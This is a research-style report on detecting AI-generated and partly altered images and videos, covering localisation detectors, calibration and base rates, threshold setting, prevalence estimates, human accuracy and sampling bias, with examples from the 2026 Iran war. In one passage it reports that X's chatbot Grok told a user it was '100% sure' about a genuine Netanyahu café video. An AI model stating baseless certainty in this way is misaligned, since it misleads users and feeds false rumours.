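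The second method needs no training on synthetic material. Like D3, it measures the distance between the embeddings of neighbouring frames, but it looks for distances that are unusually large compared with those nearby. It then marks everything between the first and last of these jumps as synthetic. Precision rose to 83% and recall to 54%, and the method raised a false alarm on only five of 100 untouched videos.

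These results depend on visible joins between real and synthetic footage. The generator started from a real frame but did not have to end on one, so the return to genuine footage was probably abrupt. An ordinary cut between two genuine shots would presumably produce a similar jump, which makes the method a poor fit for edited news footage. In one untouched video, the method marked 406 frames as synthetic because of a sudden change of light or a jerk of the camera. In a spliced video, it marked 323 frames when only 161 were synthetic.

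*Explainable Forensics of Manipulated Segments in Untrimmed Long Videos* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger and harder test called TASLE. Its 12,472 videos run from 2 to 124 seconds, and the AI-made part usually makes up 30% or less of the video. In some videos, a generator produced a new segment from real reference frames, often both the first and the last, which makes the joins smoother. In others, a tool removed or replaced a single object, such as a vehicle or a pedestrian, for part of the video.

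Their detector, MSLoc, works in two stages:

1. A small, fast model examines the video in two-second windows, using eight frames from each. It sorts the windows into four classes: genuine, synthetic, a change from genuine to synthetic, and a change back. The system then joins neighbouring suspicious windows into candidate intervals.
2. A multimodal language model examines each candidate, with many frames from near its edges and only a few from the middle. It adjusts the start and end times and writes an explanation.

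Feng and colleagues scored the detectors on slices of a hundredth of a second using F1, which combines precision and recall. An F1 of 55 could mean, for example, that 55% of the material a detector flagged was synthetic and that it flagged 55% of the synthetic material.

| Detector | Familiar sources and generators | New generators | New source, edited by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BusterX++, as released | 8 | 4 | 4 |
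| BusterX++, retrained on TASLE | 34 | 39 | 28 |
| D3 | 35 | 39 | 27 |
| MSLoc, first stage only | 68 | 63 | 47 |
| MSLoc, complete | 70 | 67 | 55 |

Detectors made for short clips do badly on mixed videos, even after retraining. Part of MSLoc's advantage comes from its classes for the two kinds of transition. The same small model had an F1 of 68 on familiar material with those classes, and 55 when trained to choose only between genuine and synthetic. Showing a language model the whole video at once also worked poorly. Trace, a model for finding moments in videos, scored 42 that way and 69 when given the first stage's candidates.

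The second stage cannot recover a segment that the first one missed. The last column of the table is also the most relevant to a fact-checker, who rarely knows where a video came from or what made the insert. A score of 55 is high enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first, but too low to support a published statement that seconds 20 to 25 are fake.

Training a detector to locate synthetic material within a video may also make it better at ordinary detection. In *VidForensics-M1*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed a random segment from each of a set of genuine five-second clips and had a generator fill the gap, so they knew exactly which part was synthetic. They then trained a multimodal model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each example and training rewards the better ones.

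The usual reward depends only on whether the answer labels the clip correctly. Liu, Lu and colleagues also checked the interval the model named. They divided the time shared by the predicted and true intervals by the total time the two cover, and required a score of at least 0.7. If the true insert runs from second 1 to second 3, an answer of 1.2 to 3 scores 0.9 and passes, while 2 to 4 scores 0.33 and fails. Answers with the wrong label received no reward, whatever their interval. Among correctly labelled answers, the researchers moved some of the reward from those that failed the interval test to those that passed. If four answers are correctly labelled but only one passes, that answer receives 1.75 and the others 0.75 each, so the average remains 1.

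On ViF-Bench, a separate test of synthetic clips from many generators, accuracy was 72.5% after training on labels alone and 82.8% after training on intervals as well. Adding intervals raised recall from 63% to 73%, and the published figures imply that it cut the false-positive rate from about 18% to 7.5%. Rewarding written explanations instead of intervals gave 76.6% accuracy. A model rewarded only for labels can succeed by using irrelevant cues, such as the clip lengths that misled Skyra. Many of these cues are useless when the model must also identify the right seconds. But ViF-Bench scores only whole-clip labels, so these results do not measure how precisely the model finds an insert in a longer video.

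### Separating a picture from the post around it

A screenshot of a post mixes the picture with captions, account names, buttons and sometimes a generator's visible watermark. For 126 AI images in WildAIGC-Bench, Yu and colleagues compared the file as it circulated with a crop containing only the picture. Cropping raised the recall of visual detectors by an average of 5 percentage points and that of specialist multimodal models by 4.6 points, but lowered that of general multimodal models by 12.8 points.

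Cropping probably helps visual detectors because many of them shrink the file to a fixed size or examine only its centre, so the surroundings take up part of a limited input. Yu and colleagues also blurred everything outside the picture, without changing the picture's size, to separate this effect from distraction by the surrounding text. Their detector PE-518 caught 13 of the 126 images in the original files, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping, so both effects may play a part.

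General models lose because they had been using the surroundings as evidence:

| What the crop removed | Images | Change in general models' recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| A sign of AI generation and text about the claim | 12 | −45 points |
| Only a sign of AI generation | 25 | −23 points |
| Only text about the claim | 44 | −11 points |
| Neither | 35 | +1 point |

The remaining ten images were unclear. In one case, GPT rejected a picture of a train because it had a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora, then accepted it as plausible news footage once the watermark was gone. In another, GPT flagged pictures of two cricketers celebrating together as unlikely to be from the final named in the Instagram caption, but accepted them without the caption.

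A checker should therefore give visual detectors the crop, and give general models both the cropped and uncropped versions. If a general model changes its verdict, its stated reasons may show whether it relied on the picture or the text. A verdict based on the caption is about the claim rather than the picture, and a genuine photograph with a wrong caption could raise the same doubts. The test cannot show how often that happens, because none of its 638 genuine photographs had a separate crop.

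### Comparing an edit with its original

For 20 of the edited images, Yu and colleagues also had the original photograph. A detector got a pair right only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original as real. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 detectors accepted both images. One pair consisted of a storefront photograph and a copy from which an editor had erased two parked vehicles, and no detector got that pair right.

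Gemini did best, with eight pairs correct. Its recall and false-positive rate on the whole collection imply about twelve, so these edits were harder for it than the average AI image. FakeVLM got six pairs right, but it flags so many images of both kinds that about seven would be expected even if its answers for the two images in a pair were unrelated. There are only 20 pairs, so small differences between detectors could easily be due to chance.

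The scores contain slightly more information than the verdicts. B-Free scored the edit higher than the original in 13 pairs, although it classified both images correctly in only four. Three other detectors ranked 14 pairs correctly, compared with about ten expected from guessing. But the threshold that separates an edit from its original differs between pairs, and a checker who has only the edited version cannot know where to set it.

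A checker who has both versions of a photograph can compare them and hardly needs a detector. Two vehicles appear in one version but not in the other. The comparison shows what the edit changed, which a detector's score does not. The comparison alone does not show which version came first or whether AI made the change. For that, the checker needs an earlier publication date, the photographer's file or a watermark.

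### Searching for the source footage

EVID-Bench tests whether AI models can make this kind of comparison for video. The model first uses sampled frames to identify people, places or events to search for. It then searches the web for related videos, compares any promising result with the suspicious video, and either explains what is false or searches again. Its answer is a list of specific findings, such as a replaced face or two events spliced together. Each video has three to five findings that the model should identify.

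GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, identified 61% of these points and fully explained 43% of the videos. On videos that combined genuine footage from several sources, it identified 82% to 99% of the points, depending on the type of edit. On videos with an inserted synthetic segment, it identified 17% of the points and fully explained 8% of the videos, and no other model identified more of the points.

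The difference makes sense because a search can find both recordings if someone splices a cycling race in Tokyo into one in Paris, while a generated segment has no source to find. Yu, Yang and colleagues report that models often detected the extra material but identified it as footage from another real video. Finding the original should still expose the insert, because the rest of the video will match. But the models often stopped after finding a matching source, without identifying what had changed.

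More searching did not always help. In one video, someone had replaced the faces of three first-aid instructors. With up to six rounds of searching, the system found the original and identified all three swaps. With up to eight, it also found an unrelated first-aid tutorial, compared the two, and concluded that the video had false branding and outdated medical advice. It then identified only one of the swaps.

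The researchers selected the videos to be hard, which lowers all these scores. They revised or discarded any AI alteration that Gemini-3.1-Pro or GPT-5.5 could recognise just by looking at the video. Three people with editing experience, who could also search the web, identified 65% of the points in a sample of the videos with AI-made parts, while GPT-5.5 identified 11% to 17% on the full set, depending on the type of alteration. Gemini-3.1-Pro also wrongly reported manipulation in 17% of 60 untouched videos, and two Claude models did so in 5%.

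Full Fact advises readers to look for clearer copies of a clip by searching its key frames with tools such as Google Lens. This is quick, but when the researchers searched 16 evenly spaced frames from each video with Google Lens, they found the original for 26% of the videos, compared with 60% for GPT-5.5's text searches. Search engines index cover images more reliably than frames from the middle of a video, so a checker should also search for the names, places and events that a clip seems to show.

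### What a usable verdict records

A verdict on posts like these should record at least three things: which part is synthetic or altered, what kind of change someone made, and whether the change affects what the post claims. The table lists these for posts from this section and for two earlier posts, the sharpened picture of the Fairford suspects and the Galata Tower photograph that Instagram labelled.

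| Post | Part | Kind of change | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iranian bases | Clips 1, 2 and 4 | Probably fully synthetic | These clips are not evidence of the strikes |
| The same post | Clip 3 | None found | Probably shows a real strike in June 2025 |
| Duterte protest | Sound and text overlay | Added, AI use not established | Turns a Serbian protest into one for Duterte |
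| Storefront | Two parked vehicles | AI removal | Hides the fire hazard |
| Fairford suspects | Probably the whole picture | AI enhancement | Faces unreliable, arrest still real |
| Galata Tower | A speck of dust | AI removal | None |

The third entry requires a person, or at least a stated question, because a detector cannot determine from the pixels alone what a post is meant to prove.

A verdict also needs to distinguish "genuine" from "not checked", since many detectors sample only a few frames of a video. The record should keep the word "probably" where the evidence supports nothing stronger, as with all four clips in the Iranian compilation.

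Meta already collects part of this information. When one of its fact-checkers rates a post, they say whether the falsehood is in the caption, the sound, all or part of the video, or the combination of media and caption. Meta then applies the rating to other posts that match in that respect. Fact-checkers had rated several versions of the Serbian footage false because of the added chants, but Meta's system did not match the eight-second video to them. The extra song was one of the differences.

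The Oversight Board considered the song a minor variation that left the same debunked claim in place. It also acknowledged that looser matching could automatically penalize a post that corrects the claim, such as one showing the same footage with a voice explaining that it is fake. Separate entries for picture and sound would reduce this risk. The finding that the pictures come from Serbia could apply to every copy, and a reviewer would only have to judge the new soundtrack.

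Researchers need the same detail to test detectors. Jia and colleagues argue that video tests should record which intervals are synthetic, state the rule for classifying the whole video from those intervals, and report partial edits separately from fully generated scenes. With this record, a researcher can later count the Iranian compilation as one synthetic post, three synthetic clips out of four, or mixed media, whereas a single "AI" entry allows only the first of these counts.

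### One label or several

One argument for a single label is that platforms often can't tell how much of a post was changed. Watermarks and metadata markers often don't show this, and localisation is still too unreliable to apply automatically to millions of posts. A label that says only "AI info" avoids any claim about extent. Each additional grade would give creators another boundary to dispute and the platform another way to mislabel a post. Few viewers would read the details anyway, judging by how rarely they click on Meta's label.

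A partial label can also mislead viewers. If a platform marks three clips in a compilation as AI-generated, viewers may assume that it has verified the fourth. Lyu and Farid found no signs of AI in that clip, but this doesn't establish where or when it was filmed.

However, a single label puts the same notice on a photo with a speck of dust removed and on an image of an invented missile strike. Photographers complained about this, and a viewer who has seen the notice on many ordinary pictures has less reason to take it seriously on a fabricated one. The label can also discredit genuine evidence. Anyone who wanted to deny the attack in the third Iranian clip could point to an AI label on the whole video. The Oversight Board noted in its decision on the Haifa video that people had dismissed authentic material as fabricated during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela.

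Under Meta's fact-checking rules, as the Board described them in the Duterte case, fact-checkers cannot rate a post merely for being inauthentic once it carries one of Meta's AI labels, but they can still rate a separate false claim. A mixed post could therefore get a vague label instead of a more precise finding.

The two arguments mostly concern different posts. Software that labels an upload within seconds rarely has enough evidence to justify more than a general notice. When a person has reviewed a widely shared post, the platform has a more detailed finding and loses little by publishing it. Meta's High Risk labels, which only staff can apply, follow this division in principle, and the Board has asked the company to use them far more often. The Board also wants Content Credentials to be visible to users wherever they exist, which would let interested viewers see a file's recorded edits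 without adding more grades to the label.

For the Iranian compilation, a general notice saying "Contains AI-generated material" is more accurate than one saying "AI-generated", which is false for one of the four clips. The reviewed version could add that the third clip probably shows a real strike from June 2025 and the other three are probably AI-generated.

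## Turning detector scores into decisions and counts

On 15 March 2026, two weeks into the US-Israeli war against Iran, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee in a Jerusalem café. Rumours of his death had spread for days, partly because X users thought a press briefing showed him with six fingers on one hand. In the café he held up both hands to show five fingers on each.

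Some users ran the clip through Hive, a commercial detector, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, report that anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts presented this number as proof that he was dead. Other detectors reached the opposite conclusion, according to Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*

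The video was genuine. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the café posted its own pictures of the visit, and that the beams and shelves in the video matched September 2025 footage of the interior. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the picture or sound, while two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results from their tools. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three more expert teams judged the video very likely authentic and attributed the blurred background and smooth skin to a phone's portrait mode. Blachez and colleagues instead suspect a filter or light edit, and think the blur caused Hive's score.

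These findings did little to stop the rumour. Deccan Herald reported that when a user asked X's chatbot, Grok, about a café video, it answered "Yes, 100% sure". Netanyahu posted a second video the next day, and a Community Note labelled it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger in some frames. He posted a third a day later, with the US ambassador. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that such doubt gives people who want to dismiss real evidence.

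### Why 96.9% is not a probability

A detector is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 97% of the items it scores at 97% are synthetic. Many detectors are not calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that image classifiers commonly use a formula called softmax to convert their raw outputs into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These values look like probabilities, but the conversion doesn't ensure that they match frequencies. In the paper's example, a model for detecting vehicles in images gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Grok's "100% sure" has even less basis, since a chatbot can write such a phrase without calculating any probability.

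Even a well-calibrated detector loses its calibration when the mix of posts changes. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, derive this from Bayes' theorem, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds that an item is synthetic = strength of the evidence × (synthetic items ÷ genuine items)

If a detector was trained on equal numbers of synthetic and genuine items, a score of 97% means odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, that an image is synthetic. This also gives the strength of the evidence, because such an image is about 32 times more common among synthetic items than among genuine ones. The odds on a platform are this number multiplied by the ratio of synthetic to genuine posts there. If only 5% of posts are synthetic, that ratio is 1/19, so the odds drop to 1.7 to 1 and the probability that the image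 is synthetic is 63%. If 1% are synthetic, the probability is 25%.

This calculation assumes that the likelihood ratio is still 32 to 1 on the new material. New generators change that ratio, and so do genuine videos with unusual processing, such as a blurred background.

The source of a post matters for the same reason. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates wartime footage, told Chowdhury that proving a video on an official government account is AI-generated is "a completely different level of proof" from proving it of a random TikTok video. If one in 1,000 videos on such accounts were a deepfake of the leader, evidence 32 times as likely with a deepfake as with a real video would raise the probability that a given video is a deepfake to only about 3%.

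Scores from different tools are also hard to compare. In spring 2026, Blachez and colleagues gave five commercial detectors 15 authentic news and satellite images related to the Iran war, and counted any score of 50% or more as an AI verdict. ScamAI flagged six images, ZeroGPT flagged three, and AI or Not flagged one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. Hive's result is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because a tool that wrongly flags 18% of such images would still flag none of 15 about one time in 20.

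The researchers then had AI tools brighten the same images and blur parts of the background. The detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of these versions. ScamAI's co-founder said his tool classifies any real image with an AI filter as manipulated, while Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for full generation or heavy editing. Two tools can therefore give the same picture opposite scores and both be right by their own definitions.

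### Choosing and resetting a threshold

If a detector produces a reliable probability that an item is synthetic, the threshold for flagging it should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability exceeds the harm of a false accusation divided by the combined harm of a false accusation and a missed fake. If a false accusation is 19 times as harmful as a missed fake, the probability has to exceed 19/20, or 95%.

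If a detector is calibrated on equal numbers of real and synthetic items, a score of 95% means a 95% probability that a post is synthetic only where half of all posts are synthetic. Where 5% of posts are synthetic, the same probability requires a score of 99.7%, and where 1% are, it requires 99.95%. A test with a few hundred photographs is too small to show how often a detector gives genuine images scores that high.

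Most published tests use a threshold of 0.5. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues found that detectors often give images from unfamiliar generators lower scores than images from the generators they were trained on, so many synthetic images fall just below the threshold. To correct this, they label about 100 images from the new collection and move the threshold to minimise the sum of the two error rates.

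On GenImage, this method raised the average accuracy of the detector RINE from 82% to 98%. On images from one generator, GLIDE, accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, so RINE's scores already separated these images well from real ones and only its threshold was wrong. Part of that success may come from GenImage's file formats, which differ between real and generated images. But the method also raised the accuracy of the detector AIDE by 15 points on another collection, whose images were compressed as JPEGs at quality 90.

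A new threshold can't help when the scores of real and synthetic images overlap almost completely. An older detector, CNNSpot, was 50% accurate on images from the generator VQDM before the threshold change and 51% accurate after it.

The method also gives both error rates equal weight. That suits a test set that is half synthetic, but on a feed where 1% of posts are synthetic, its threshold could produce far more false flags than correct ones. A second version needs no labels and puts the threshold in the valley between two peaks in the distribution of scores. It worked nearly as well for RINE, but where synthetic posts are rare, the second peak may be too small to find.

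### How prevalence changes precision

Yang and colleagues report a precision of 88.6% and a recall of 85.3% for Meta's own detector, but no false-positive rate. We can calculate that rate if we know what share of the test posts was AI-generated. They don't report that share either, but they prepared the test data in the same way as the training data, 15% of which was AI-generated. Assuming the same mix, 1,000 test posts would include 150 AI-generated ones, and the detector would catch about 128 of them. At 88.6% precision, it would flag about 144 posts in total, so about 16 of the 850 other posts would be flagged wrongly, a false-positive rate of about 1.9%.

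With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision depends heavily on how common AI posts are:

| AI share of posts | Correct flags per 100,000 posts | False flags per 100,000 posts | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 21,330 | 1,450 | 94% |
| 15% | 12,800 | 1,650 | 89% |
| 5% | 4,270 | 1,840 | 70% |
| 1% | 850 | 1,920 | 31% |

As prevalence falls, the number of false flags hardly changes, because most posts are genuine in every row. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to prevalence, and at 1% prevalence more than two thirds of the flags are wrong.

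The result depends heavily on AI posts making up 15% of the test set. If half of the test posts had been AI, the same published precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of 11%, and precision at 5% prevalence would be 29% instead of 70%. Anyone who publishes a detector's precision should therefore also publish its false-positive rate or the share of AI posts in the test set.

### From flagged share to prevalence

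The same arithmetic works in reverse. A researcher who has run a detector on a sample knows what share of posts it flagged and wants to know what share is synthetic. The flagged posts consist of synthetic posts that the detector caught and genuine posts that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

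Epidemiologists use the same correction when estimating disease prevalence from an imperfect test. The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if every post were genuine, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for synthetic posts the detector missed.

The table shows what it would mean if each of four detectors flagged 5% of a sample, based on the error rates Yu and colleagues measured on WildAIGC-Bench.

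| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Implied prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 15.5% |
| DDA | 37.7% | 8.5% | −11.8% |

B-Free's misses and false flags nearly cancel out, so its corrected figure is close to the raw 5%. PE-518 misses more than three quarters of AI images and has few false flags to offset those misses, so the true share would be three times the flagged share.

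A prevalence cannot be negative, but DDA's negative result is still informative. A detector that wrongly flags 8.5% of genuine photographs should flag more than 5% of posts even if none are synthetic. Unless the result is a fluke of a small sample, DDA's false-positive rate must be lower on these posts than on WildAIGC-Bench. Replacing the negative number with zero would hide this difference.

The correction also magnifies errors. Yu and colleagues estimated B-Free's false-positive rate from 20 false flags among 638 photographs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 4.8% from sampling error alone. Across that range, the implied prevalence would vary from under 1% to nearly 9%. Estimates from B-Free are least reliable where synthetic posts are rare, because most of the detector's flags there are false.

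### Why error rates do not transfer

A detector's error rates depend on the material it is tested on. This is a bigger problem than chance variation, which a larger test would reduce. B-Free's false-positive rate was 3% on WildAIGC-Bench but 28% on X posts with Community Notes, where its recall was 53%. If B-Free flagged 35% of a new sample, its rates on WildAIGC-Bench would imply that 96% of the sample was synthetic, while its rates on the X posts would imply 28%.

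Recall varies at least as much. The ten visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested had recall between 21 and 70 points lower on WildAIGC-Bench than their average recall on eight other collections. PE-518 had the largest drop. If its average rates on those eight collections applied, a flagged share of 5% would mean that between 2% and 3% of posts are synthetic, rather than 15.5%.

Neither figure is likely to be right for an ordinary feed, which has more obvious AI pictures than WildAIGC-Bench but also more screenshots and heavily compressed photographs. The combined effect of these differences is hard to predict. For example, only five of the ten detectors were more accurate on genuine photographs in WildAIGC-Bench than on those elsewhere.

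### Checking a random subsample by hand

The safest solution is to measure the detector's errors on the sample itself. A researcher draws one random subsample from the posts the detector flagged and another from those it did not, then has people determine the origin of each post drawn.

In an invented example, a detector flags 500 of 10,000 posts. The checkers examine 200 of the flagged posts and find that 120, or 60%, are synthetic, which suggests 300 among all 500. They also examine 400 of the 9,500 unflagged posts and find that 12 are synthetic, which is only 3% but suggests 285 among all 9,500. The estimated total is 585 synthetic posts, or a prevalence of 5.9%. The detector's estimated recall on this material is therefore about 51%, and its false-positive rate is about 2%.

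A team that checked only the flagged posts would have found 300 synthetic posts and reported 3%. Checking more flagged posts would not show what the detector missed.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged posts, because each of the 12 synthetic posts found among them stands for about 24 posts. The 95% margin of error is about ±1.6 percentage points. Checking 600 posts drawn at random from the whole sample, without a detector, would give a margin of about ±1.9 points, so the detector improves the estimate only slightly. Its main benefit is that checkers confirm 132 synthetic posts instead of about 35. The larger number helps anyone measuring how many synthetic posts carry an AI label, provided they weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their true sizes.

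### How well people recognise synthetic media

A hand check depends on the checkers' accuracy, and people who judge by eye alone often do little better than chance. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 users a mixture of real photographs and hard-to-spot Midjourney images. The users were right 54% of the time, took about seven seconds per image, and improved little with repeated attempts.

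Results for video are similar. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) tested 87 viewers, who judged 60% of clips correctly. They recognised 79% of the AI clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those made from a text description. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, and had particular trouble with nature scenes.

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), which introduced RRDataset, found that people correctly identified about 80% of real images but only 58% of AI images of everyday scenes. Recognition fell to 40% for images of what the researchers call special scenes. A short practice session with examples improved accuracy by 4 points on real images and 14 points on AI images.

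False alarms matter most for a count. If the checkers in the invented example had judged all 10,000 posts by eye, with the accuracy people achieved on everyday scenes, they would have called about 22% synthetic. The true figure was 5.9%, and most of the excess would have been genuine posts.

Professional experience seems to help less than one might hope. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, who had unlimited time and could zoom in. The analysts were right 72% of the time, which Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) describes as about the same as the general public.

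The analysts then had 30 minutes of training in spotting distorted anatomy, plastic-looking textures, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and culturally implausible scenes. Their accuracy rose by 9 points (95% interval 3 to 15). Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. Such a gain on real photographs is unusual. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier course that improved recognition of generated faces by nearly 20 points but made people 5 points worse on real ones. However, the analysts took part in 2024, and newer generators may no longer make the errors they learned to spot.

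Comparable measurements for professional fact-checkers are hard to find. A contributor to GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI image authentic because the hand had five fingers. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a rule that once worked can later cause errors. The same rule also made a real video of Netanyahu look fake because of a shadow on his palm.

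### How far checkers agree

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together, and suggests that group discussion can succeed where individuals fail. But a group can also share a mistake, as the Community Note about Netanyahu's ring shows. In Liang and colleagues' test of crisis footage, all five reviewers accepted the same 633 synthetic clips as real. Reviewers who see only the clip can therefore all agree and still be wrong.

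Agreement is still worth measuring, because frequent disagreement shows that the rule for what counts as synthetic is unclear. But the raw percentage is misleading when synthetic posts are rare. Two checkers who each marked a random 5% of posts as synthetic would agree on 90.5% of them, almost always because neither had marked the post. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two checkers who each marked 5% of posts agreed on 96% of them, kappa would be (96 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5), or 0.58.

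Two people should check each post without seeing the detector's score or each other's verdicts, and a third can examine the posts on which they disagree. Someone who already knows that a tool rated a clip 96.9% AI is likely to find ordinary details suspicious, such as a coffee cup in the scene.

### Which evidence settles a case

People classify posts most reliably when they have evidence from outside the picture. Yu and colleagues accepted a creator's disclosure, a comparison with the original, a visible mark from a generator or a published investigation as proof that an image was AI-made. They took findings about invisible watermarks from fact-checkers' reports and did not guess the generator from an image's style. They left out images if AI involvement remained uncertain. For genuine photographs, they relied on photographers' credits, editorial records and archives.

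Finding an earlier copy of an image is often the fastest way to classify a post. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a picture that supposedly showed Hezbollah and Lebanese soldiers capturing towns in northern Israel in 2026. A reverse-image search found it in a May 2023 Reuters upload from a military exercise. The post was therefore miscaptioned, and a count of synthetic posts should leave it out.

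A generator's mark can establish that an image is synthetic. Some pictures of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran still had the logo of Google's Gemini in the corner. An online tool traced another picture, of Netanyahu in front of a whiteboard plan involving Spain, to OpenAI's software. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) adds that no established news outlet had reported such a scene. The lack of reports supports the verdict but would not be enough alone, since many real events never reach the news.

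When a checker finds no original or mark, they can compare the picture with reliable images of the same place or object. Tuquero's colleagues at PolitiFact rejected a video that appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking because the lines on its deck did not match those in news photographs. They used the same method to support the authenticity of the café video. Such a comparison can show that a scene is false, but not always that AI produced it.

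Visual flaws and detector scores are weaker evidence. AI Forensics' *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery* (2025) advises calling an image likely AI-generated only if it shows more than one of the guide's listed signs. The New York Times tested detectors, and its article *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* concludes that they can help confirm a suspicion but are hard to rely on for a definitive ruling. Two flaws may also have the same cause. Users cited a pocket that seemed to jump and coffee that did not move as separate proofs against the café video, but heavy compression probably explained both.

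Some posts will have no original, disclosure or watermark, and checkers should record these as unresolved. Dropping them from the count would assume that they are synthetic as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because a good fake is harder to resolve than a credited press photograph. It is better to calculate prevalence twice, first treating all unresolved posts as genuine and then treating them all as synthetic. In the invented example, if 20 of the 400 unflagged posts were unresolved, in addition to the 12 synthetic ones, the two results would be 5.9% and 10.6%.

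## Sampling posts, and what small sets of flagged posts can show

During the first two weeks of the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the fighting. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that they reached millions of people on platforms such as X, TikTok and Facebook. The count shows that synthetic war footage circulated widely. It doesn't show what share of posts about the war were synthetic, because nobody counted the other posts. It also can't show how often platforms labelled such footage, since the fakes that reporters found may differ from those they missed.

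*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) calls missing totals like these the "denominator problem". To get a denominator, a researcher needs a sampling frame, the list or stream of posts they sample from. The result describes the posts in that frame, which may not be the ones they wanted to study.

| Sampling frame | Population the result describes |
|---|---|
| Posts flagged by users or fact-checkers | Posts that someone saw, suspected and took the time to report or write about |
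| Search results for a topic | Posts that the platform's search ranks highly for those words at that time |
| Posts with AI hashtags | Posts whose creators openly mention AI |
| A new account's feed | Posts that the platform recommends to a user with no history |
| Posts flagged by a detector | Posts that this detector classifies as AI, including genuine ones it misjudged |
| Posts drawn at random | All public uploads that still exist, most of which few people have seen |

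Estimates of how much TikTok content is AI-generated depend heavily on which posts are sampled. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group AI Forensics, found AI imagery in about a quarter of the top search results for hashtags such as #history and #health. The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified nearly 60% of the videos it was shown as mass-produced AI content, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Kapwing also reviewed TikTok's pages for popular tags and found that only 1.3% to 1.6% of the fitness, music and fashion videos there were AI slop, according to Net Influencer.

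The AI Forensics figure dates from June 2025 and Kapwing's from May 2026, so growth in AI content may explain part of the difference between them, but not the difference between Kapwing's own two results. None of these figures is the share of all TikTok videos that are synthetic. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* also mentions that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but this is another large count given without a total to compare it with.

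### How flagging distorts the labelling rate

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 AI posts that should carry a label, and 600 of them do. Users flag 1% of the labelled posts and 5% of the unlabelled ones, because they see less need to flag a post that is already labelled as AI.

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelling rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All AI posts | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Flagged AI posts | 6 | 20 | 23% |

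Someone who studied only the 26 flagged posts would conclude that the platform labels less than a quarter of its AI content. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because whether a post has a label, which is what the researcher wants to measure, affects whether it enters the sample.

The size of the bias depends only on the ratio between the two flagging rates:

labelled ÷ unlabelled in the flagged set = labelled ÷ unlabelled on the platform × (flagging rate of labelled posts ÷ flagging rate of unlabelled posts)

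In the example, 600/400 is 1.5, and multiplying by 1/5 gives 0.3, or 6 labelled posts for every 20 unlabelled ones. If users were ten times as active and flagged 10% of labelled posts and 50% of unlabelled ones, the set would grow to 260 posts, but the apparent labelling rate would still be 23%.

The same formula shows which true rates could lie behind an observed 23%:

| Unlabelled posts are flagged | True labelling rate |
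|---|---:|
| Half as often as labelled ones | 13% |
| Equally often | 23% |
| Twice as often | 38% |
| Five times as often | 60% |
| Ten times as often | 75% |

Researchers seldom know which row applies. To find out, they would need a representative sample of AI posts, with a record of which ones users had flagged and which had a label. They could then measure the labelling rate directly from that sample and would no longer need the flagged set.

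Meta does not let fact-checkers rate a labelled post merely for being inauthentic. This rule biases any collection of their ratings, which will contain few labelled posts however well the labelling works.

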